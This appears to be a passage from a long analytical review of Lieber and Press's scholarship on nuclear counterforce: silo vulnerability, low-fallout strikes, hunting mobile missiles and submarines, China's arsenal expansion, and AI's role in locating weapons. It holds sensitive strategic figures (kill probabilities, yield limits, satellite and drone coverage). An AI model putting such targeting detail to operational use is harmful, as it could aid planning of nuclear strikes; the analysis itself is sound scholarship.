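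Lieber and Press modeled how these improvements would affect an attack on 200 silos, roughly the number Russia had. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the kill probabilities above, and the rest come from Lieber and Press.

| Attack on 200 silos | Silos expected to survive |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III in 1985, two warheads per silo | 42 |
| Minuteman III in 2017, two per silo | about 14 |
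| W88, two per silo, 80 percent reliability | about 8 |
| W88, two per silo, 90 percent reliability | about 2 |
| The same, with failed missiles replaced | 0 |
| W88, three per silo, without replacements | 0 |
| W76 with the new fuse, two per silo | 1 |

The zeros are rounded. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of success, firing three at each silo leaves an average of 0.2 silos intact, so there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. Lieber and Press also warn that the model leaves out launch on warning and the quality of the attacker's intelligence. They present the results as showing a trend in technology and don't claim to measure how vulnerable a particular country is.

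In 2018, *Physics and Society*, a newsletter of the American Physical Society, printed letters about a shorter version of the paper. Two of the writers, Carr and MacDonald of MIT, found the argument about silos credible but didn't think it mattered much, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that many countries keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and command them from bunkers. This is a good answer for an attack in peacetime, but once the aircraft and launchers have left their shelters, the attacker has to find them.

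### Strikes with little fallout

Better accuracy also allows smaller explosions, which can reduce fallout. A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground draws debris into its fireball and spreads it as radioactive fallout. Exploding the weapon higher up avoids most of this, but the height needed to prevent fallout rises faster with yield than the height from which the blast can crush a silo, so only small weapons can destroy a silo while avoiding most fallout. Lieber and Press calculated the limit as 0.35 kilotons against a 3,000-psi silo and 50 kilotons against a 1,000-psi shelter for mobile missiles. A 0.3-kiloton bomb would need a CEP of 10 to 15 meters to be highly effective. They thought the B61-12, a new guided version of the B61, could probably achieve this.

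To compare high-yield and low-yield strikes, Lieber and Press used Defense Department software to simulate two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. Nobody outside government knew where the real sites were, so they chose locations around the country's edges. One attack used ten W88 warheads detonated at ground level, and the other used twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs detonated high enough to limit fallout. Both attacks had a better than 95 percent chance of destroying each site. The simulated W88 attack killed millions of people across the Korean peninsula. The attack with the smaller bombs killed about as many people as a conventional operation might, provided the sites were outside cities.

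The comparison supports their point about fallout, but a disarming strike would have to hit far more than five sites. Lieber and Press suggest elsewhere in the paper that an attack on North Korea might involve 100 targets. At four bombs per target, aircraft would have to drop 400 bombs before North Korea could fire. A country could also move its weapons into cities so that an attack would kill more people. Lieber and Press reply that sensors are easier to hide in cities, so the weapons would be easier to find.

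### Finding mobile missiles

Lieber and Press call the improvement in sensing a revolution and describe five trends behind it. Militaries use more kinds of platforms, including drones, sensors hidden on the ground or seabed, and computer intrusions. The sensors collect more kinds of signals, and they can monitor a place continuously instead of taking snapshots. Resolution has improved too. The first US spy satellites could make out objects 25 feet across, but by 2017 commercial satellites had a resolution of one foot. Images now reach analysts almost immediately, while photographs from a U-2 spy plane once took at least a day.

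Lieber and Press tested this argument on mobile missiles with a hypothetical US-led hunt for launchers in North Korea. They assumed that the launchers stay in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some of them disperse in a conflict. In their scenario, intelligence agencies find the garrisons and learn the launchers' usual routes before the war. During the war, wide-area sensors detect possible launchers, and other sensors look more closely to identify them.

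Much of the detection relies on radar satellites because they can see at night and through cloud. Lieber and Press mapped North Korea's roads and calculated which ones a satellite could see past the mountains. On average, a satellite could see 90 percent of the roads on a usable pass. Each satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day, and a combined fleet of 20 US and allied satellites would leave gaps between passes as short as 24 minutes.

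Only six of those satellites were American. The others belonged to Germany, Italy, Japan and Israel, and the estimate assumes that all four countries would share their data during a war. The six American satellites alone, at 2.5 passes a day each, would leave gaps averaging 96 minutes. The assumption that a satellite can spot moving trucks across a strip 150 kilometers wide also has only indirect support. It draws on a study that tracked ships, and one of the study's authors told Lieber and Press that the method should work for trucks.

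Drones would fill some of the gaps:

- Four drones circling 80 kilometers outside North Korea could watch 54 percent of its roads.
- Four stealthy drones inside the country, each allowed five minutes to fly toward a suspected launcher, could identify targets along 84 percent.
- Together they would cover 97 percent.

Keeping four drones inside the country at all times would take at least 12 aircraft, without counting any that North Korea shot down.

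The 97 percent is the share of roads that sensors could see, and seeing that share is much easier than destroying 97 percent of the launchers. Radar may show only that something the size of a truck is moving. A drone then has to reach and identify it, someone has to keep track of it, and a weapon has to arrive before it hides. At 40 kilometers an hour, the speed Lieber and Press assume, a launcher travels 16 kilometers in a 24-minute gap and more than 3 in the drone's five minutes. If, for example, detection, identification, tracking and the strike each worked 90 percent of the time, about a third of the launchers would escape. Lieber and Press don't estimate how many would escape.

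Lieber and Press suggest that the United States might not wait for certainty before striking. If North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the United States might attack a large vehicle on a road near a missile garrison without confirming that it was a launcher. That would speed up the search for mobile launchers, but it would also make decoys more useful.

Russia and China are much harder cases. Lieber and Press acknowledge in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to either, because both have more territory, larger arsenals and better defenses. Ludvik thinks readers could easily overestimate how exposed mobile missiles are.

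### Submarines then and now

The evidence on submarines comes mostly from the Cold War. Lieber and Press rely heavily on Austin Long and Brendan Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), which argues that scholars had underestimated US efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. From the 1950s the US Navy laid networks of underwater microphones, and computers on shore picked out the faint sound of submarines. Aircraft and attack submarines then closed in. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that in the mid-1980s the navy could "identify by hull number the identity of Soviet subs".

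According to Lieber and Press, the Soviets didn't realize for several years how exposed their submarines were, and then needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. They built quieter boats and longer-range missiles, which let the submarines stay in bastions, the defended waters near the Soviet coast. This history makes it hard to call submarines invulnerable by nature. It also shows that a rich country could recover from a serious weakness without being attacked in the meantime.

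In *New Era or New Error?*, a letter to *International Security*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019) object that the history of hunting Soviet submarines is weak evidence about American ones. They argue that Lieber and Press simply assume that better sensors and computers will help hunters again. Physics limits how far the sound of a quiet submarine can travel before it fades into the noise of the ocean. An analysis of whether an enemy could secretly follow the whole US fleet should therefore start with the maximum distance at which it could hear one boat. Neither Lieber and Press nor their most comprehensive source attempts this calculation.

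Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, had raised a similar objection in *Physics and Society*. Lieber and Press replied that the new generation of US submarines would have to evade the sensors of the next 30 to 40 years as well as today's. That is a reason to be cautious about the future, but it doesn't supply the missing calculation or show that US submarines are becoming easier to find now. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon described them as "virtually undetectable" on patrol, according to Defense One (2020).

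The most detailed later assessment, Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), contradicts Lieber and Press on the trend itself. It compares the American, Russian and Chinese fleets and concludes that new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over the next 20 years. Hunters must find several submarines and track them for the length of a crisis or war, and defenders can disrupt every step with jamming and decoys. Sensors, mines and underwater drones are also easier to install and maintain near home than off a distant enemy's coast. The distances at which submarines can hear one another seem to be shrinking, and nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew detected the other in time.

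Hunting missile submarines also takes attack submarines away from other work. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 by late 2022, and in a conventional war it would need them to sink ships, strike land targets and gather intelligence. But guarding bastions limits Russia and China too, because the ships and aircraft that do it can't be used elsewhere.

China's submarines are the weakest of the three fleets. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, cite a 2009 US naval intelligence estimate that China's Type 094 missile submarine was noisier than the Delta III, a Soviet submarine from the Cold War. To reach the open Pacific, the Type 094 has to pass through straits between islands that the United States and its allies control, where seabed sensors can detect even very quiet boats. The older JL-2 missile has a reported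 range of 7,200 kilometers, so a submarine armed with it had to make that trip before it could hit the continental United States. China has since developed a longer-range missile, the JL-3, and is working on quieter submarines.

### Countermeasures and the Chinese test case

Lieber and Press expected countries to respond with jammers, decoys, anti-satellite weapons and movements timed to avoid satellites, but gave reasons to think the hunters would stay ahead. Hunters are usually richer, they argued, and have to defeat only one of the many ways a force can stay hidden, while the hiding side has to counter every sensor. Many countermeasures also create new weaknesses. A launcher that keeps radio silence is harder to find but easier to cut off from its commanders, and if North Korea keeps its launchers off coastal roads, there is less area to search.

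Carr and MacDonald complained that this part of the paper listed trends that all favored the side hunting for nuclear forces and did not compare the two sides. They have a point, because Lieber and Press calculate how much the sensors can cover but discuss jamming and decoys without quantifying them. The North Korean coverage figures are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

Lieber and Press conceded in 2016 that "given enough time and motivation", many countries could make their forces much more survivable. In 2017 they wrote that this option was open mainly to countries with considerable resources, and they expected poorer countries with advanced rivals to struggle. They still questioned further arms cuts, because cuts leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy. They also doubted that US restraint would help much, since the United States would keep building better sensors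 and precise weapons for conventional wars. Carr and MacDonald thought conclusions this large needed much stronger evidence.

China is a useful test because it had few weapons and faced far stronger rivals. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China could have retaliated after a Soviet first strike in 1984, or an American one in 2000 or 2010. In all three cases, its ability to retaliate was far from assured. This supports Lieber and Press's view that survivability isn't automatic, and fits their 2006 judgment of China's force.

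The result fits poorly with Lieber and Press's explanation of why nuclear states compete. If vulnerability drives competition, China should have hurried to make its arsenal less vulnerable decades earlier. Wu infers that China needed very little certainty of retaliation to believe it could deter an attack. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, the announcement of a seminar Wu gave on the model, attributes the arsenal's vulnerability partly to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and its preference for political control over survivability. Ludvik argues more generally that stronger enemies considered attacking the arsenals of several small nuclear powers, but that none of those crises ended in a disarming strike because conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography also held the attackers back.

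Li and Wu write that China has come under more pressure in recent years. They compare its roughly 500 warheads with the 5,244 in the US inventory and argue that changing either number by half would make little difference to how many Chinese weapons survived a US strike. They think it matters more whether US intelligence can find the weapons, and they see American work on satellites that detect moving vehicles as a direct threat to China's mobile missiles.

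Missile defense adds to the problem. The United States has 64 interceptors, so if it fires four at each incoming warhead, it can engage only 16 warheads. But even a small defense could matter after a first strike, as Lieber and Press had argued about Russia in 2006. China can release light balloons that look like warheads to a radar in front of them, but a US radar in South Korea would see them from behind, where a cheap decoy may look different. China could also disguise the back, at additional cost.

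## Since 2020: The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution, China's larger arsenal and AI

*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) tries to explain why states with secure second strikes still compete for arms, allies and territory. In the acknowledgments, Lieber and Press recall a University of Chicago workshop where colleagues went through the manuscript and convinced them that it was really an argument against Jervis and Waltz's theory of the nuclear revolution.

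The explanation has three parts, which Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, sets out in a review of four recent books about the theory:

- To be safe in a war, a state needs a force that no conceivable first strike could destroy, and such forces are hard to build.
- A state that has one can lose it when a rival's technology improves.
- Even if both sides can retaliate, they may still fight a conventional war, and the losing side then has a reason to use nuclear weapons.

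The argument about technology is revised from the 2017 paper. The newer material is about how much retaliation deters and what a losing side would do.

### How much retaliation is enough

Sauer's letter in Lantis and colleagues set the lowest standard for deterrence, a single accurate and invulnerable weapon. He could hardly imagine a threat to vital US interests serious enough to justify losing a major American city. Wirtz thought that even a "remote possibility" of retaliation would deter. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes this view as the optimistic side of a long dispute. Pessimists answer that deterrence must also work during a war, against an enraged or desperate enemy.

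Press notes that nearly every nuclear power has rejected the optimistic view for its own arsenal, and that China, long the exception, has now rejected it too. But a government may guard against risks it considers remote, so the weapons it buys are weak evidence of what would deter its enemies.

The book's historical evidence begins with wars that ruined whole societies, from ancient Melos and Carthage to Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Craig and Amadae quote its conclusion that the possibility of such losses "did not deter the combatants from going to war", but they don't accept the comparison with nuclear war. Rome chose to destroy Carthage, and other states that lost ancient wars suffered far less. West Germany and Japan were prospering soon after 1945. In a general nuclear war, the weapons themselves would cause the catastrophe, whatever the victor intended, and they would also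 destroy allied countries that neither side wanted to punish.

This is a good objection, and the speed of nuclear losses strengthens it. Governments kept fighting through enormous losses in the world wars, but those losses built up over years, and each government could hope to win before they got worse. A leader considering a nuclear strike would have to accept the risk of similar losses within hours, even if the strike mostly worked.

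US planning in the 1950s is better evidence because it concerned nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press argue that US analysts had a fairly accurate picture of the small Soviet force, despite public alarm about a "missile gap". They say the US still planned its massive first strike. In the 1960s US leaders came to see threatening to start a general nuclear war as suicidal, but some kept the goal of a rapid disarming strike.

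Lieber and Press conclude that the small Soviet force was "a double-edged sword". It made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but in a war it would have drawn a massive strike. The American war plans support this distinction between peace and war, and they count against Sauer's standard. But the United States made concessions over Berlin and Cuba while it had such plans, so Sauer may have been right about what a president would decide to do.

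Brendan Green doubts that anyone can say in advance how much damage is enough to deter a great power. Replying to critics in the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues, he writes that he wouldn't be surprised if a typical great power accepted millions of deaths and trillions of dollars in damage, as long as it survived as an organized state and its rival didn't. Glaser, in the same roundtable, thinks the damage would far outweigh anything the two sides were fighting over. Nobody has tested either view, and the answer probably depends on what a leader expects to lose by holding back.

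### The losing side in a conventional war

Lieber and Press had already argued in 2016 that a leader losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to force a ceasefire. In the book, they call this coercive nuclear escalation, a term that also covers threats and demonstrations. The enemy could hit back but would risk more nuclear strikes by doing so. Analysts attribute a similar strategy to Russia.

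A secure second strike doesn't remove this danger and may add to it. If both sides are sure that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. According to Avey, President Eisenhower mentioned the idea at a National Security Council meeting in 1958 but was skeptical of it.

The book also points to attacks on nuclear powers by states without nuclear weapons. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, and China fought the United States in Korea. Craig and Amadae reply that the theory predicts peace between nuclear powers, so these wars don't contradict it. Avey points out that a nuclear state fighting a non-nuclear one doesn't have to ready its arsenal against a disarming strike, so there are fewer ways for the war to turn nuclear by accident than in a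 war between nuclear powers.

The Kargil War of 1999 is a closer test, because India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons. Pakistan was losing and diplomatically isolated, and it agreed to withdraw its forces rather than use nuclear weapons to force a settlement. But India chose early on not to widen the war. Avey thinks this was probably partly because it feared nuclear use, including by lower-level Pakistani commanders acting without orders.

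Kargil therefore only partly supports Lieber and Press's argument, which mainly concerns leaders who expect to lose power or their lives if they are defeated. Pakistan's leaders weren't in that position. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the argument that leaders facing defeat might escalate this way rests on incentives and war plans.

### Other explanations for the competition

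Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons have helped to prevent great-power war. Avey asks why they are so confident of this, since their own arguments imply that a state might be able to win a nuclear war, or might fight a conventional war while its nuclear arsenal protects it. He suggests that fear of losing control keeps the peace. As war gets closer, both sides ready their forces, more things can go wrong, and leaders begin to notice the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy learned that a U-2 had strayed into Soviet territory and complained that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word".

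If Avey is right, vulnerable arsenals make a crisis more dangerous, and that danger makes leaders more cautious. But this works only if leaders recognize the danger in time and still have enough control to stop.

Craig and Amadae accept the book's technical claims but object that it treats American choices as if the international system had forced them on Washington. They say it leaves out the turn in the 1970s toward plans for fighting and winning a nuclear war, which James Schlesinger promoted and President Carter approved in 1980. In their view, no new Soviet capability required this turn. They also object to its prediction that the United States "will" develop ways to counter Chinese retaliation, because Washington was still debating whether it should.

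Green's *The Revolution that Failed* covers the same years and agrees that the balance was delicate, but its argument doesn't depend on a disarming strike being possible. Green argues that competition is worthwhile even if neither side ever escapes MAD. A state that makes its rival unsure of keeping a second-strike capability can make that rival more cautious, reassure its own allies, and force the rival to spend money protecting its weapons.

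His theory also explains what kind of competition the United States chose. Because the Americans were better at technology and the Soviets at building in quantity, Washington used arms control to limit numbers while it improved accuracy and submarine hunting. Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made agreements harder to verify.

As evidence of a delicate balance, Green cites a 1976 State Department assessment. The department estimated that by the mid-1980s, with the new MX missile in service, a US first strike could destroy nearly 90 percent of Soviet strategic warheads, which it called "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike". But if the Soviets had about 10,000 warheads, about 1,000 would have survived. The prospect of such a strike could have worried Moscow a great deal without giving Washington a usable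 option, which fits Green's theory better than one that depends on escaping MAD.

Glaser concedes, "somewhat reluctantly", that the Soviets had grounds to doubt their future second strike, and that the theory of the nuclear revolution may need qualifying. He doesn't accept that the American force was delicate, because although US bombers and ICBMs were each vulnerable, the best attack on one would have warned the other. He also thinks a state gains little by making its rival uncertain, so it should usually avoid threatening the rival's second strike. Green replies that US officials valued the effects on allies and on Soviet spending, which Glaser says little about.

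Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on China's nuclear strategy, sees a gap in Green's account because US leaders rarely explained how a larger or better arsenal would help them in a crisis if the Soviets could still destroy American cities. She also suggests that a book testing the theory of the nuclear revolution on China would be called *The Revolution that Succeeded*, because China had kept a small force for retaliation only. Green admits that he can't explain China's Cold War policy. He says his theory is wrong about China's current policy if Beijing stops well short of being able to destroy the United States as a society.

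### China and Russia since 2006

China had 18 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 2006, and its arsenal was far larger by 2023. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) estimated that China had about 350 deliverable warheads and was on course to double that number within a few years. They also counted 350 additional ICBMs. The Pentagon projected that China would have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035. Li and Wu's 2024 estimate of about 500 warheads suggests that the arsenal kept growing.

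Lieber and Press had expected the US first-strike capability against China to last "a decade or more", and Press had expected China to respond more vigorously than Russia. Both forecasts were fairly accurate, though the rapid expansion of China's arsenal came late. Sauer had predicted that neither Russia nor China would take significant countermeasures, because neither felt threatened and both needed only a minimum deterrent, but he was wrong about China. In 2021, as the expansion was getting under way, Craig and Amadae still described China as committed to a basic deterrent.

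Their forecast for Russia was less accurate. In 2006 Lieber and Press thought the age of MAD was nearly over, but in 2023 they wrote that the nuclear order of two superpowers "survived the end of the Cold War and endures today". Russia had kept a deployed force comparable to the American one under New START, a treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was also modernizing its weapons and developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defenses by reaching the American coast underwater. This doesn't prove that Russian forces would survive a surprise attack, but Lieber and Press no longer base US policy on the prospect of disarming Russia.

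It is harder to say whether US counterforce caused China's expansion. Craig and Amadae think China's decisions depend entirely on what the United States does, and Green says his theory explains the build-up. But China's arsenal had been vulnerable for decades, so vulnerability alone can't explain the timing. Press links the change to China becoming more powerful and more active abroad. American sensors and missile defenses probably mattered too, since Chinese analysts such as Li and Wu describe them as a threat, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the growth these technologies account for.

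The new missiles also show how a rich country can make its arsenal harder to destroy, even in fixed silos. The United States would need 700 warheads to aim two at each of 350 silos, almost half of what New START allowed it to deploy. Lieber and Press's 2017 figures imply that about 4 percent of silos would survive if each were targeted with two W88 warheads that were 80 percent reliable. That would leave about 14 Chinese silos, in addition to any surviving mobile missiles and submarines. The United States had too few W88s for this in 2016, so a real attack would have to use other warheads as well.

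Fourteen missiles would easily satisfy Sauer but fall far short of assured destruction. China's build-up therefore supports Lieber and Press's warning that states with vulnerable forces will compete, but it also suggests that a state with enough money can restore its second-strike capability.

### Planning for two rivals

In their 2023 brief, Lieber and Press ask what the United States should do about a larger Chinese force. They consider a joint attack by Russia and China extremely unlikely and focus more on what planners call the "third man in" problem. If Russia attacked American nuclear forces and the United States retaliated, it would have few weapons left to deter China. If Moscow and Beijing expected that prospect to hold Washington back, they might be bolder from the start.

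US policy makes the problem worse because it forbids aiming nuclear weapons at cities, even after an attack on American cities. The United States therefore needs enough surviving warheads to hit hundreds of military targets, many of them hardened, and each new Chinese silo adds another. The quickest remedy would be to load one or two thousand reserve warheads onto existing missiles. Lieber and Press warn that Russia and China would probably respond by building more.

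They propose a hybrid strategy instead. Against a country such as North Korea, the United States would keep threatening to destroy whatever nuclear forces remained after a first attack. It would deter a massive Russian or Chinese attack on American cities by threatening to retaliate against theirs. They suggest about 100 warheads for Russia and at least another 100 in reserve for China. An arsenal of 1,000 might be enough to guarantee that 100 survived.

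Lieber and Press argue that the present policy wouldn't spare civilians anyway, because many military targets are in cities and destroying many others would require ground-level explosions, which spread fallout. They expect legal objections but note that the United States adopted its current position on targeting civilians only in 2013.

The proposal would stop US requirements for retaliation from rising with every new Chinese missile. It may slow the arms race less than hoped, because the United States would also keep and gradually improve the weapons that threaten Russian and Chinese forces. If Beijing is expanding its arsenal because of those weapons, it would still have a reason to continue.

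### Whether AI can find the remaining weapons

Press wrote in 2023 that AI was already helping to sort raw intelligence and pick out hidden or moving targets. He expected it to improve as it trained on more data about submarines and missile launchers. He also hoped quantum sensors would improve detection, though the skeptics he cites think mature ones are about a decade away.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI would make a disarming strike reliable, though they think it could help an attacker find weapons, disrupt command systems and intercept missiles. They made their case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit.

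Mobile missiles are the most promising target. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI already sorts such data well. China shows its launchers in public parades, which provides images for training. Faster analysis would also shrink the area that an attacker has to bombard, though AI can't shorten the attacking missile's flight. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometers after 24 minutes, but only about 50 square kilometers after six.

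Many of the countermeasures are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads or driving the launchers faster. A defender can do these things without AI as good as the attacker's.

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks nearly all radar and light, and the oceans are getting noisier. AI might combine faint sounds with magnetic disturbances and satellite images of a submarine's wake. But it can't recover a signal that never reaches a sensor, and putting enough sensors in the ocean would be slow, expensive and visible. Defenders could also confuse the search by playing recorded submarine sounds underwater. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine.

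Winter-Levy and Lalwani find cyberattacks on command systems the hardest to assess. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough to help the rest of a first strike succeed. But states have backup systems, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

Trust is also a problem, because no country can rehearse a disarming strike on another's whole arsenal. A president who ordered one because an AI system appeared to have located every Chinese weapon would risk losing American cities if the system was wrong. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI can also help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he expects it to work as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective.

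Press's partial answer is that even skeptics concede that commanders will be less confident that their own forces can survive. Even if doubt keeps an attacker from striking first, a defender's doubts can still lead to the dangerous reactions that Lieber and Press warned of in 2006. On the other side of the debate, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect arms races and a greater risk of accidents, even if every major power keeps the ability to retaliate.

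They differ more over what happens if AI improves very quickly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead could undermine MAD. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility seriously, because their case depends on rivals having time to adapt. They worry especially about AI analysis of data that a country already collects, because a rival would notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean but might not know that someone had found a better way to analyze data from existing ones.
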